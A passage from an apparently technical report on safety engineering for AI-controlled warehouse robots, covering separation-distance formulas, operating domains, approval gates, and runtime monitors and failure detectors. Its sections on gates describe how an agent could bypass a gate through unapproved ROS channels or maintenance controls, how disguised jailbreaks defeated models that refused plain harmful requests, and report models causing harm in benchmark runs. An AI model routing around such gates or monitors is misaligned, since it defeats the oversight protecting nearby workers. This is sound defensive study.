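| Trigger | Any change to the model, sensors, firmware, gripper, loads or floor; any contact or near miss; six months since the last test |

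Yang and colleagues also want the owner to record "go", "conditional go" or "no go" whenever the system moves from one stage to the next. A conditional go might let the robots run at half speed until someone has tested them on a wet floor.

### Where the 1.4 metres comes from

Engineers call this kind of limit speed and separation monitoring. A robot needs time to detect a person, react and stop, and the person may keep walking towards it all the while. The robot therefore has to start stopping when the gap is at least:

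distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + robot stopping distance + intrusion allowance + measurement uncertainties

Himmelsbach and colleagues quote the same terms from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that ISO 10218 has since absorbed. The specification lists two measurement uncertainties, one for the person's position and one for the robot's. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the formulas into its Annex L. ISO (2025) labels that annex "normative", so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it. The same arithmetic works for a robot's driving base, although other standards cover the base.

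Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that time, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before its brakes act and 0.2 metres while braking. The operator allows another 0.2 metres for intrusion and 0.1 metres for the two uncertainties together, which brings the total to 1.4 metres.

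Some of these inputs are measured and others are assumed. The 1.6 metres a second is the fixed walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855, which uses 2.0 for a reaching hand, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. It doesn't cover running. A worker jogging at 3 metres a second would need 2.1 metres, so the safety calculation depends on a ban on running in robot aisles, and the contract should include that ban. A lower speed is sometimes defensible. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres a second because of the size of the workspace. That assumption would cut the distance in the warehouse to 1.0 metre, but a packer in an open aisle has room to walk at full speed.

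The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, the humanoid study gives the allowance as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, the allowance is 128 millimetres.

Reaction time runs from the moment a sensor samples the scene to the moment the brakes act. Yang and colleagues divide it into sensing, perception, the model's computation, communication and actuation. The average reaction time is the wrong figure for setting a limit, because many cycles take longer. Even a delay that 99% of cycles stay below is exceeded about once every ten seconds if the system runs ten cycles a second.

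If the robot also has to consult a remote server before it brakes, which takes another 0.3 seconds, its reaction time rises to 0.4 seconds. The person covers 1.28 metres and the robot covers 0.4 metres before braking, so the required distance rises to 2.18 metres. The area to keep clear around each robot grows from about 6 square metres to 15. To keep the original 1.4 metres, the robot would have to slow to about 0.4 metres a second. These figures assume the network responds on time. The gap closes at 2.6 metres a second, so a further two-second delay would add 5.2 metres to the required distance.

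Any check that has to finish before the robot can brake must run on the robot itself, because waiting for a remote check would add to its stopping distance. A check before a job begins can be remote because the robot isn't moving yet. For example, an approval gate can use a server to check whether a robot may enter an aisle.

The operator can set one fixed separation distance for the worst case or, as ISO/TS 15066 allows, have the system recalculate it from the actual speeds. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common setup where a laser scanner watches two zones. The robot stops if someone enters the inner zone, and slows in proportion to how far they have come into the outer one. If the inner zone ended at 1.4 metres and the outer at 2.4, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.9 metres away.

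These limits can greatly reduce a robot's output. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm doing a pick-and-place task near a person for 15,000 seconds, with the same walking speed and braking rate as in the warehouse example. Under the standard rule, the arm completed 41 laps at an average of 15% of its planned speed. A controller that predicted the person's movement from measured acceleration, and could move the arm off its planned path, completed 994 laps, though the arm did stray from that path. Because the difference in output is so large, a site manager will want a smaller separation distance. Better brakes and faster sensors are legitimate ways to get one. The easiest way is to assume that people walk more slowly, and the owner should demand evidence for that assumption.

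### Stating where the robot may work

The 1.4 metres holds only in conditions like those in which its inputs were measured. The operational design domain sets out those conditions. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot validated for a mapped warehouse aisle, with the expected lighting, floor, traffic and distance from workers, but not for loading docks or construction sites. The operator also needs a way to detect when the robot has left this domain, and a planned response.

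Most of the formal work on specifying operational design domains comes from road vehicles. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for specifying these domains, and *PAS 1883* (BSI, 2025) gives guidance on writing descriptions that follow it. ASAM, a standards association, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format that can describe the current operational domain separately from the designed one, so that software can compare the two. An earlier ASAM concept paper lists the qualities a description needs, including being measurable, verifiable, and readable by both people and machines.

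For a warehouse, this means replacing "good lighting" with, say, at least 200 lux at the camera, and "normal floor" with a minimum friction value. Yang and colleagues would give each site condition an acceptable range, a responsible party, a method of checking, a review interval, and an arrangement for giving notice of planned changes. They describe a building where, over six months, the wireless signal weakens as more devices share it, the cleaning contractor switches product, and a software update changes how the lift communicates with the robots. Only the lift update is a single event that advance notice would have revealed. Somebody has to measure the signal and the floor to find the other two problems.

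The longer an operator takes to detect a change, the more margin a limit needs. With the figures above, a robot travels 0.1 metres before its brakes act and 0.2 metres while braking, and its position may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, so it must begin stopping 0.4 metres before the edge of the loading dock. The same applies to slower changes. If a technician checks floor friction once a month, the robots might run on a slippery floor for a month, so their speed limit has to be safe for the worst floor that could plausibly develop between checks.

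A robot can leave its operating domain in ways that a map and a light meter won't detect. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a wider "site envelope" that also covers workflows and the model's limits. A hospital delivery robot can be inside its mapped area but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded. A robot arm may be able to grip an object but not identify whether it is prohibited. These limits are harder to monitor, partly because, as Ando acknowledges, a model may be overconfident about situations it doesn't understand.

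Test results can show where to draw the boundary. In a hypothetical case from Yang and colleagues, a warehouse robot succeeds at 96% of tasks overall, but only 78% when the light is low and something partly hides the shelf. If the threshold for that combination is 90%, the operator can collect more training data, improve the lighting or sensors, or remove dim, obstructed shelves from the domain. Removing them is usually quickest, provided the robot can recognise such shelves. When no instrument can measure a condition directly, Yang and colleagues ask for a record of the substitute evidence and the accompanying restriction. For example, an operator can't measure whether everyone in an aisle understands the robots, but can admit only people whose badges show they have been trained.

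### Which changes reopen a limit

Yang and colleagues want the operator to identify and freeze everything that affects the robots' behaviour before they start work: the model, the surrounding software, the firmware, the calibration, the safety controller and the operational design domain. A change to any safety-relevant part creates a new system that the operator has to assess again. Ando adds prompts, maps and libraries of robot skills to this list. A company whose change process covers only "software releases" could miss an edited prompt that makes its robots handle boxes differently.

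| Change | What it may alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model or new prompt | Choice of actions, speeds and postures | Task and safety tests in the critical situations |
| Camera or scanner firmware | Reaction time, measurement error | Timing from sensing to braking |
| New gripper | Reach, weight | Robot outline in the settings; loaded stopping tests |
| Heavier loads | Braking: if it halves, 1.4 metres becomes 2.24 | Loaded stopping tests |
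| New floor finish or cleaning product | Grip and braking | Stopping tests on that floor |
| Moved shelves | How late a person comes into view | Sensor coverage at corners |
| New supervision procedure | Who responds, and how fast | A timed stop drill |

Small changes in a robot's performance can together make its original separation limit too short. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs 1.90 metres of separation when commissioned. If its reaction then slows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens by 40% and its position error grows by 10 centimetres, it needs 2.86 metres. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. With a person two metres away, the robot still meets the original limit but is 86 centimetres too close.

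Repeating every test after every change would be impractical for a company that retrains its model weekly. How much retesting is needed depends largely on whether a limit relies on the learned controller. Yang and colleagues argue that if an independent barrier controls a hazard, the operator mainly has to revalidate when the barrier, its sensor coverage, its timing or the operational design domain changes. In the warehouse, a separate scanner and brake could enforce the 1.4 metres, and the test evidence would remain largely valid after retraining as long as the robot's top speed and loads stayed the same. If only the model can recognise a leak, a rule against picking up leaking containers would need new tests after each retraining.

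This saving is harder to achieve with humanoid robots. According to the humanoid study, a robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. Retraining that controller can therefore change the stopping distance, even if the sensors and the stop button stay the same.

Yang and colleagues recommend four steps for updates. First, the new version runs without control of the motors, so engineers can compare its decisions with those of the old one. Second, a few robots use it, or the operator confines it to a limited area. Third, engineers compare the two versions in every tested situation. Finally, they extend the update to the fleet or reverse it, according to thresholds set beforehand. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a camera update leaves a robot's task success at 96% but raises its near-worst delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, which exceeds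 the limit of 100. An operator who looked only at task success would have installed the update everywhere. At the closing speed in the warehouse example, the extra 56 milliseconds would add about 15 centimetres to the required distance.

### Rules that resist conversion

An operator can turn parts of a rule like "treat people with care" into specific requirements, even though no single metric covers the whole rule. Yang and colleagues show how with the value of autonomy in an assisted-living home. Their requirements are notice before the robot records anything, task choices residents can reverse, a stop or decline control residents can use, and escalation to a caregiver only under conditions set in advance. The team tests these requirements with the people affected and names someone who can accept any remaining conflict. Each value also needs a method for contesting or revising its requirements.

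In the warehouse, a rule requiring care might become the 1.4-metre limit, a ban on carrying loads over anyone's head, and a lower speed when approaching someone from behind. The operator could also check that a robot is predictable by asking packers to watch it for a few seconds and say where it is going, because people find it easier to work beside a machine they can predict. Some rules are better applied by people than turned into a threshold. "Stop if anything seems wrong" would not work as a sensor setting, but workers can follow it if they all have a stop button and permission to use it.

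A robot could meet all these limits and still wait a metre and a half behind the same packer all afternoon. The packer would be right to complain, but the logs would contain no violation. If the rule's owner agrees, the next version of the settings can forbid robots from waiting within three metres behind a person for more than 30 seconds.

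## Approving or refusing an action before it starts

An approval gate applies the rules before a robot's motors start, whereas a worker can complain only after the robot has broken one. Qin and colleagues give one of the most detailed designs for such a gate. Their experiment supports part of the design, but several of the main figures they report follow from settings they chose.

### Agent, capability and gate

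In this design, a governance layer containing the gate sits between the agent and the motors. Each skill the agent can request, such as driving to a shelf or gripping a box, is a capability package, which may contain a learned controller.

Every capability has a manifest, a short file that software can read. Qin and colleagues give this example for picking up an object:

| Field | Entry | What the governance layer can do with it |
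|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The object and the gripper position | Compare the request with limits |
| Preconditions | Object visible, arm ready | Hold the action back until both are true |
| Postconditions | Object secured | Tell whether the action worked |
| Permissions | Manipulation | Check that the agent may use the arm |
| Risk | Medium | Decide whether a person must approve |
| Rollback | Release and retract | Choose a way back after a failure |
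| Environment | Simulation; real robots with a safeguard | Apply the rules for that place |

A manifest lets the gate check a structured request instead of interpreting free text, but someone has to write the manifest accurately. For example, releasing the object is a reasonable way to recover from a failed grasp at table height, but it is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box above a worker.

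The gate makes two checks. At admission, it checks whether the capability is registered for this environment and whether the agent has the necessary permissions. It can then accept the request, reject it, defer it or escalate it to a person. If the request is accepted, the policy check compares details such as speed, force and location with the current rules. The gate can then allow the action as proposed, modify it to comply with the rules, deny it or escalate the decision to a person. Modifying the action, for example by lowering the speed, means the agent does not need a new plan.

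### One request in the warehouse

Qin and colleagues illustrate their seven stages with a robot that fetches an object in a space it shares with people. In the warehouse, an order for a box of cleaning fluid might go like this:

1. **Goal.** The agent divides the order into driving to aisle 14, finding the box, picking it up and taking it to a packing station.
2. **Proposal.** At the shelf, the agent requests the picking skill, with the box's identity, a gripper position and an arm speed of 1 metre a second.
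3. **Admission and policy check.** The gate finds the skill on the robot's register and accepts the request. If cleaners had closed the aisle for ten minutes, it would defer it. Two packers are working nearby, so the policy check modifies the request by halving the arm speed. It would deny a request to swing the box over a packer's head, and escalate one for a box with no recorded weight.
4. **Launch.** The arm starts moving at the lower speed, and the rules that apply stay attached to the action.
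5. **Observation.** A monitor detects that one of the packers has stepped up to the shelf.
6. **Intervention.** The governance layer pauses the arm, then lets it continue when the packer has moved away.
7. **Completion.** The system logs the request, the lower speed and the pause. The agent then proposes the drive to the packing station, which needs its own approval.

The gate approves skills rather than individual movements, so it has far fewer decisions to make. If each request covered ten movements, the fleet's 10 million movements a day would need a million approvals, or about 12 a second. Software can easily handle that rate. In the simulation, the two checks together took less than a microsecond, and Qin and colleagues expect messages between programs on a real robot to add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call.

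### What the simulation found

Qin and colleagues tested the design in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using a model of an industrial arm on a mobile base. The eight tasks included driving, handling objects and longer jobs such as fetching and delivering. For each task and method, they ran 1,000 trials, 200 from each of five random seeds. Each trial used one of four sets of rules, for settings ranging from a relaxed simulation to a space shared with people. In half the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, something went wrong during the action, such as the force rising too high or a person coming too close.

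They compared the full design with five alternatives. Two of these imitate earlier filters: the "robot constitution" introduced in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) and RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during the action | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
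|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Imitation of AutoRT's filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Imitation of RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full design | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Fixed rules missed violations that depended on context, such as a high-risk action without the required human approval. In a separate run, removing the gate's admission check reduced the interception rate from 97.2% to 50.9%, and removing only its policy check reduced it to 56.7%. The gate refused no legitimate requests. The paper attributes this to the clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions in the simulator, and predicts some false refusals in practice.

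The 61.3% detection rate is little evidence of how well a real monitor would perform, because the simulated monitor had a fixed chance of noticing each violation. That chance was 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the set of rules, which averages 60%. Raising it from 0% to 100% raised detection from 0% to 96.4%. The paper discloses this relationship in a formal proposition.

Their weakest result, 24.8% detection of people who come too close, has the same cause. The simulated monitor checked for people only under the rules for shared spaces, which applied in about a quarter of the trials. Those rules would always apply in the warehouse, so detection would be roughly 90%. But that figure would also come from the authors' setting, so an operator would still have to measure how often its own sensors miss someone.

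Detection explains only part of the fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. The monitor missed 38.7% of violations, yet only 22.2% continued unsafely. Even with the monitor's sensitivity set to zero, unsafe continuation fell to 79.6%. Something else must have prevented it in about a fifth of cases, and the paper doesn't identify what. The recovery figures also depend on the simulator, where each attempt to roll back a reversible action had an 88 to 92% chance of success.

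### Other routes to the motors

Qin and colleagues prove that every request reaching the motors has passed both checks, but the proof largely restates their assumption that the gate is the only route to the motors. They also searched 240,000 logged decisions and found no request that had skipped a check. This is a useful test of the software, but the gate's log cannot include commands that bypassed the gate.

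A real robot can have several ways around its gate, such as a maintenance laptop or a joystick. On robots whose programs exchange messages over named channels, an agent can get around a gate that only limits speed on the main driving channel by sending its command over another channel or changing a setting. *ROSClaw* (2026), a gate for such robots, therefore blocks all channels and services that are not on an approved list and logs any attempt to use them. When ROSClaw was used on a four-legged robot near a volunteer, the robot also had an emergency stop that worked independently of the agent.

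An operator can test its robots by switching off the gate and trying every other way to move them. If the joystick still works, the operator has to put it behind the gate or lock it away. The emergency stop should still work, but it should only be able to stop the robot.

The gate can also fail. In the design by Qin and colleagues, no action is allowed to run if the gate crashes, which they admit could cause trouble in time-critical work. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a similar design, adds regular "heartbeat" signals between programs, because checking commands cannot reveal whether a program has stalled or lost its connection.

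A gate that approves "pick up this box" may have no information about how a learned controller will move the arm. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their design fits poorly with models that turn camera images directly into movements, and they suggest limiting the arm's speed and workspace in such cases. The warehouse needs these limits as well as a gate that approves actions.

### Filters that check the plan

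AutoRT sent more than 20 robots at a time around office buildings to collect training data. A language model read a description of the scene and proposed tasks, then was prompted again to check them against a set of rules called a constitution. The rules included an adaptation of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a ban on tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects, and limits such as the robot having only one arm. In a sample of proposed tasks, the filter caught little more than half of the unsuitable ones, and human teleoperators rejected the rest. Ahn and colleagues warn that a model is not guaranteed to follow its prompt, so they also used conventional safety controls.

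The 96.2% for the AutoRT imitation is misleading because the imitation used the same rule-checking code as the full design, so it was bound to intercept the same actions. The real AutoRT relied on a language model's judgment to filter actions, and that filter did much worse on a different set of tasks. The imitation was also bound to score zero for detection because it had no monitor, whereas the real robots had human supervisors.

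RoboGuard relies less on a model's judgment. The operator writes general rules, such as not harming anyone. While the robot works, a language model uses the robot's current map to translate these rules into temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order of events. This model is not given the user's instructions. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan step by step and replaces it if it breaks a condition. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. In simulation, it reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from nearly all to a few per cent, and on a wheeled robot it stopped every attack they tried.

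RoboGuard also rechecks plans as the map changes. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard created a rule that kept the robot away from them. However, it does not monitor the movement itself, so it would not detect an arm pressing too hard.

### When the rules are wrong

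Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its conditions, but the language model can write the wrong conditions. Some tests, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard would also fail if its map were badly wrong, since it would not protect a person missing from the map.

The same problem appears in the simulation by Qin and colleagues, where 17 of 507 unauthorised actions in one set of trials passed both checks and got through. They give the example of an agent using a registered capability outside the environment where it is permitted. In the warehouse, a robot could use a fast carrying mode in a shared aisle when that mode is approved only for the fenced test hall.

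Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested RoboGuard against hazards that its rules did not anticipate. RoboGuard authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands in their benchmark and 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. Some of these household tasks were dangerous only because of the combination of object, place and person. In others, the command left out something important, such as what was in a bottle, or the danger arose only after the robot had finished. For example, a warehouse robot could slowly set a pallet down in front of a fire exit without breaking any rule about speed or distance.

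Obi and colleagues' own gate, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for hazards and fixed rules to decide how to respond. If it finds a hazard that matches none of its templates, it holds the command until a person writes a new one. SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The comparison favours SafeGate because Obi and colleagues also built the benchmark, and RoboGuard's developers had concentrated on malicious instructions. SafeGate asked for clarification on only about 28% of the ambiguous commands. Still, holding a command when no rule covers the hazard is a sensible default, and an operator could copy it without adopting the rest of the system.

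### Permitted steps, forbidden sequences

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is safe in the current state from whether the mission authorises it at that time. A gate has to check both, because an action can be authorised but unsafe, such as taking a box to the right loading bay while someone is kneeling there. The paper defines a whole run as safe if every action in it was safe, and authorised if every action was authorised. However, even complete rules for single actions can miss a dangerous sequence.

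Whether that is enough depends on what the "state" includes. Suppose one robot puts a bottle of bleach into a tote, and a second robot adds a bottle of acidic limescale remover. Each robot has permission to handle its product, and each movement is gentle. But if both bottles leak, the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A gate that checks only the robot, the product and the movement would approve both steps. A complete history of either robot would not reveal the danger, because neither robot handled both bottles.

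Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that can catch this. Each rule is a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken, s\* the action it proposes and Σ a record shared by the whole fleet. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. For the warehouse, Σ would list the contents of each tote, and the rule would return 1 when a robot proposed to add acid to a tote containing bleach. The gate can update a few stored facts after every step instead of rereading the full history each time.

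They combine the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

The score is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, if the rules are independent. Kaptein and colleagues maintain that adding rules does not artificially inflate it. But 50 rules that each return 1% give a score of 39%, which is far too high if many of them cover the same danger. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most practical rules would return only 0 or 1, and then the problem disappears.

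*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes dangerous sequences in its tests of robot arms. In one, the user asks the robot to move a pan onto a wooden board and then to put it in the user's hands. Both requests are ordinary, but the pan has been heating and could burn the user. The stronger models rarely made this type of mistake, although Claude Opus 5.5 placed a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. The gates in *LEASH* receive only the last five actions and, when a new instruction arrives, the earlier rounds. That may be enough for a short kitchen task, but it may not be enough when a hazard lasts all afternoon, such as bleach left in a tote.

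### Gates on a physical arm

Qin and colleagues left tests on physical robots for later work. Zhu and colleagues tested a different gate on a real robot arm, and their results, published in November 2026, are the best evidence so far that gates can reduce harm on such an arm. General-purpose models controlled the arm in 13 tasks that each contained a hazard, such as a laptop in the path of a drink. The researchers counted potential harm as harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand was a failure even if the knife stayed in the gripper.

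One system has three gates. A task gate screens the instruction, an action gate reviews each step, and a commit gate pauses the robot for another check just before it opens its gripper or pours. Each gate sends the current camera images to a small, fast model that returns a safety score, and rejects the action if the score is too low. An ordinary language model took about 20 seconds per decision, which is too slow for a task with ten or more decisions. With the faster model, the gates lengthened an average simulated task from 245 to 249 seconds.

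Without gates, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each caused harm in 2 of 13 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5. With gates, the total fell from 12 harmful runs in 52 to none, which is hard to attribute to luck. The evidence for any single model is weak, because 13 runs without harm support only a harm rate below about 23%, by the 3/n rule of thumb.

Grok 4.7's harmful runs fell from 10 to 5. Some of the harm occurred because it moved unsteadily and hit the table and its own wrist camera. A gate that judges whether an action is appropriate can do little to prevent harm when the arm carries out an approved action badly.

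With the gates, the four safer models handled 11 of the 13 tasks correctly, counting justified refusals. None completed the other two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In both, the robots mostly refused or kept well away. This is a serious limitation for a warehouse, where a robot that stops whenever a packer is close would be safe but of little use.

### Safety inside the model or outside it

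A model with good safety training can recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. Ravichandran and colleagues found that their planning model, without RoboGuard, refused almost every plainly worded harmful request. In simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon without gates caused harm in 9.1% of runs, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna with gates caused harm in 12.7%. Some of that difference is due to Luna's clumsier movement, but the result shows that a gate does not make up for a poor model.

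If a robot relies on training alone to refuse dangerous actions, nothing else stops it when training fails. The model that refused plain requests complied with most of the disguised ones. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, add that training data rarely include catastrophic accidents, the failures that matter most. They argue for two checks outside the model. One reviews the meaning of a plan, because a collision filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous. The other limits motor commands, because a model that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision.

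A gate outside the model can still share the model's weaknesses. In *LEASH*, the planner and the gates use the same written rules, and both rely on learned models. In simulation, the task gate let through about half of the unsafe instructions, and the stronger planners refused those themselves. *LEASH* did not test the gates and the shared rules separately, so their individual contributions are unknown. If the rules left out a hazard, both the planner and the gates might miss it. An operator should prefer fixed code for limits that can be written as numbers or lists, and use a learned judge for the rest.

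Gates and training work best together because their effects multiply. If the warehouse robots make a million requests a day and one in a thousand is unauthorised, there are 1,000 unauthorised requests a day. A gate that intercepts 96.2% of these would let 38 through. Without a gate, training that cut unauthorised requests by nine tenths would leave 100. With both, about four would get through if the gate still caught the same share. It might catch a smaller share, since the requests that remain after training could be the least obvious ones.

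These rates are invented or come from a simulation. But the number of bad requests can change suddenly when a supplier retrains the model, while the gate's rules stay under the operator's control. The operator should therefore put every rule that must not be broken into the gate, even if the model already seems to follow it.

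## Monitoring the machine and keeping records

An approval gate allows or blocks an action based on what the sensors show before it starts. Once the arm is moving, the operator still has to watch for five problems. The robot may break a limit, for example by continuing to move with a person less than 1.4 metres away. A part may wear out or fail. Conditions at the site may drift outside the operational design domain. The cameras may show something unlike the learned controller's training data. Finally, a task may fail even if the robot breaks no limit, as when the gripper closes beside a box and the robot delivers nothing to the packing station. These problems need different monitors, because a scanner that detects people well cannot detect an empty gripper.

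### Checking events against a formal rule

Limits are the easiest to monitor because the operator has already expressed them as numbers. The usual method is runtime verification, which checks a stream of events against a formal rule while the system runs. *RyBench* (2026), a framework for comparing runtime verification tools, treats the stream as a "trace" and the check as a test of whether that trace belongs to the set of traces that satisfy the rule.

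Most of the rule languages build on temporal logic. Linear temporal logic covers order, such as "the arm never lifts before the gripper has closed". Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, so an engineer could write the separation rule as:

always (distance < 1.4 m → speed = 0 within 0.5 s)

Each time the distance falls below 1.4 metres, the monitor starts a half-second timer. It reports a violation if the timer runs out before the robot has stopped. A further extension, metric first-order temporal logic, handles events that carry data, such as a tote number. It could express the ban on adding acid to a tote containing bleach, if the monitor receives events from every robot.

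A monitor can read the messages between a robot's programs without changing them. In ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, an "action" is a longer job such as driving to a shelf. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) applies monitoring and enforcement to these actions. *RTAMT* (2025) covers monitors that calculate robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies or breaks a rule. If a robot must stay at least 1.4 metres from people and the nearest person is 1.9 metres away, the margin is half a metre. An operator who logs the smallest margin on each trip can see it shrink before any robot breaks the rule.

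The monitor's verdict depends on the events it receives. If the scanner misses a crouching worker, the trace contains no person and the monitor finds no violation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that even a correct alarm doesn't settle what the response should be.

### Worn parts and changed conditions

For hardware, the simplest monitors compare motor current, temperature and battery voltage with the manufacturer's limits. It is harder to notice a part that still works but has become less precise. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, score each capability by dividing the variance its task permits by the variance the robot achieves:

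reliability = σ²(required) / σ²(actual)

The score drops to zero once the actual variance exceeds the permitted one. Suppose a warehouse robot's position error is allowed a standard deviation of up to 2 centimetres. A new robot with a standard deviation of 1.6 centimetres scores 4 / 2.56 = 1.56. If worn wheels raise the standard deviation to 1.9, the score falls to 1.11, and at 2.1 it is zero. A technician who watches the score can replace the wheels before it reaches zero.

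Variance measures only scatter, though. A misaligned camera might place every box exactly 5 centimetres too far left and still have low variance. To detect that error, the robot has to measure something whose position it has already stored, such as a marker on its charging dock.

A program monitors the operational design domain by comparing current sensor readings with the limits in its written specification, such as minimum light and floor friction. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that methods of measuring such conditions are largely unstandardised.

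*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system do not always match the boundaries of the data that matter to a learned component. For example, the lighting and floor could both be within specification when a supplier starts wrapping its boxes in mirrored film, which did not appear in any training image.

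### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for such inputs directly. One technique, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. Engineers give the first random weights and freeze it, then train the second to imitate its outputs on camera data from successful runs. The second network matches the first closely on familiar images but poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between their outputs serves as a score for how unfamiliar an image is.

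Inputs can change quickly or slowly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot. A program that compares each image with those from the previous minute would detect the lights going out, but not dust building up on a lens over six months. It would need a fixed reference from the day the robot entered service to detect the dust.

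Learned controllers can often handle unfamiliar inputs, so an unfamiliar input also doesn't prove failure. A robot that stopped for every new parcel design would get little work done.

### Detecting a task that is going wrong

Failure detectors for learned controllers try to predict whether the task will succeed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combined an unfamiliarity score with a measure of how scattered the controller's proposals are. At each step, the controller generated many candidate movements, 30 for one real task and 256 for the other, and the detector calculated their entropy. Candidates scattered everywhere suggest trouble, but two tight groups far apart may only mean that the robot could sensibly pass an obstacle on either side. Variance would be misleading because it can be high in both cases. The detector raised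 an alarm when both scores, added up over recent steps, were too high. It needed ten successful runs per real task and no examples of failure.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on successful and failed runs of a two-armed robot. The detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure. Before the robot moves, the detector also predicts the result of the proposed movement and scores that prediction. Either score can trigger an alarm.

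In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke the internal activity of a robot's learned controller into features and named those that reliably coincide with a recognisable state or decision, such as "gripper closing next". Their detector learns how these features behave in successful and failed runs.

| Study and task | Test runs | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | When the alarm came |
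|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: shaping a rope into a pretzel | 20 | All | 30% | 85% | 33% of the time allowed |
| Römer and colleagues: pushing a chair to a table | 20 | All | 7% | 96% | 27% of the time allowed |
| Liu and colleagues: folding cloth | 40 | At least 43% | At most 57% | 71% | 22–52% through the run |
| Liu and colleagues: stacking plates | 40 | At least 80% | At most 20% | 90% | 16–21% through the run |
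| Liu and colleagues: picking up cubes | 40 | At least 60% | At most 40% | 80% | 16–27% through the run |
| Ahmed and colleagues: putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot | 19 | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 80% | Median 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Ahmed and colleagues: stacking cups | 22 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 8 | 72% | Not given |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 50%. Liu and colleagues did not publish separate detection and false-alarm rates for the real robot, so the table gives limits derived from their balanced accuracy. The timing ranges are estimates based on the difference between balanced accuracy and a second score that gives less credit to late alarms.

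None of these detectors is good enough to protect a person, though several could prevent wasted trips. The rope task included ten failures, and by the 3/n rule of thumb, detecting all ten is evidence only that the miss rate is below about 30%. Römer and colleagues also chose the settings that scored best across their test environments, including these two. The results from Ahmed and colleagues are for the best of several monitors they had specified in advance, and the results for their main monitors could be due to chance.

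The warning times also leave less time to intervene than they appear to. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the person in charge stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so a warning two seconds before the stop came at about the moment of failure. Liu and colleagues recorded alarms without letting them affect the robot, so their study does not show how many failures a warning would have prevented.

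### Setting the alarm threshold

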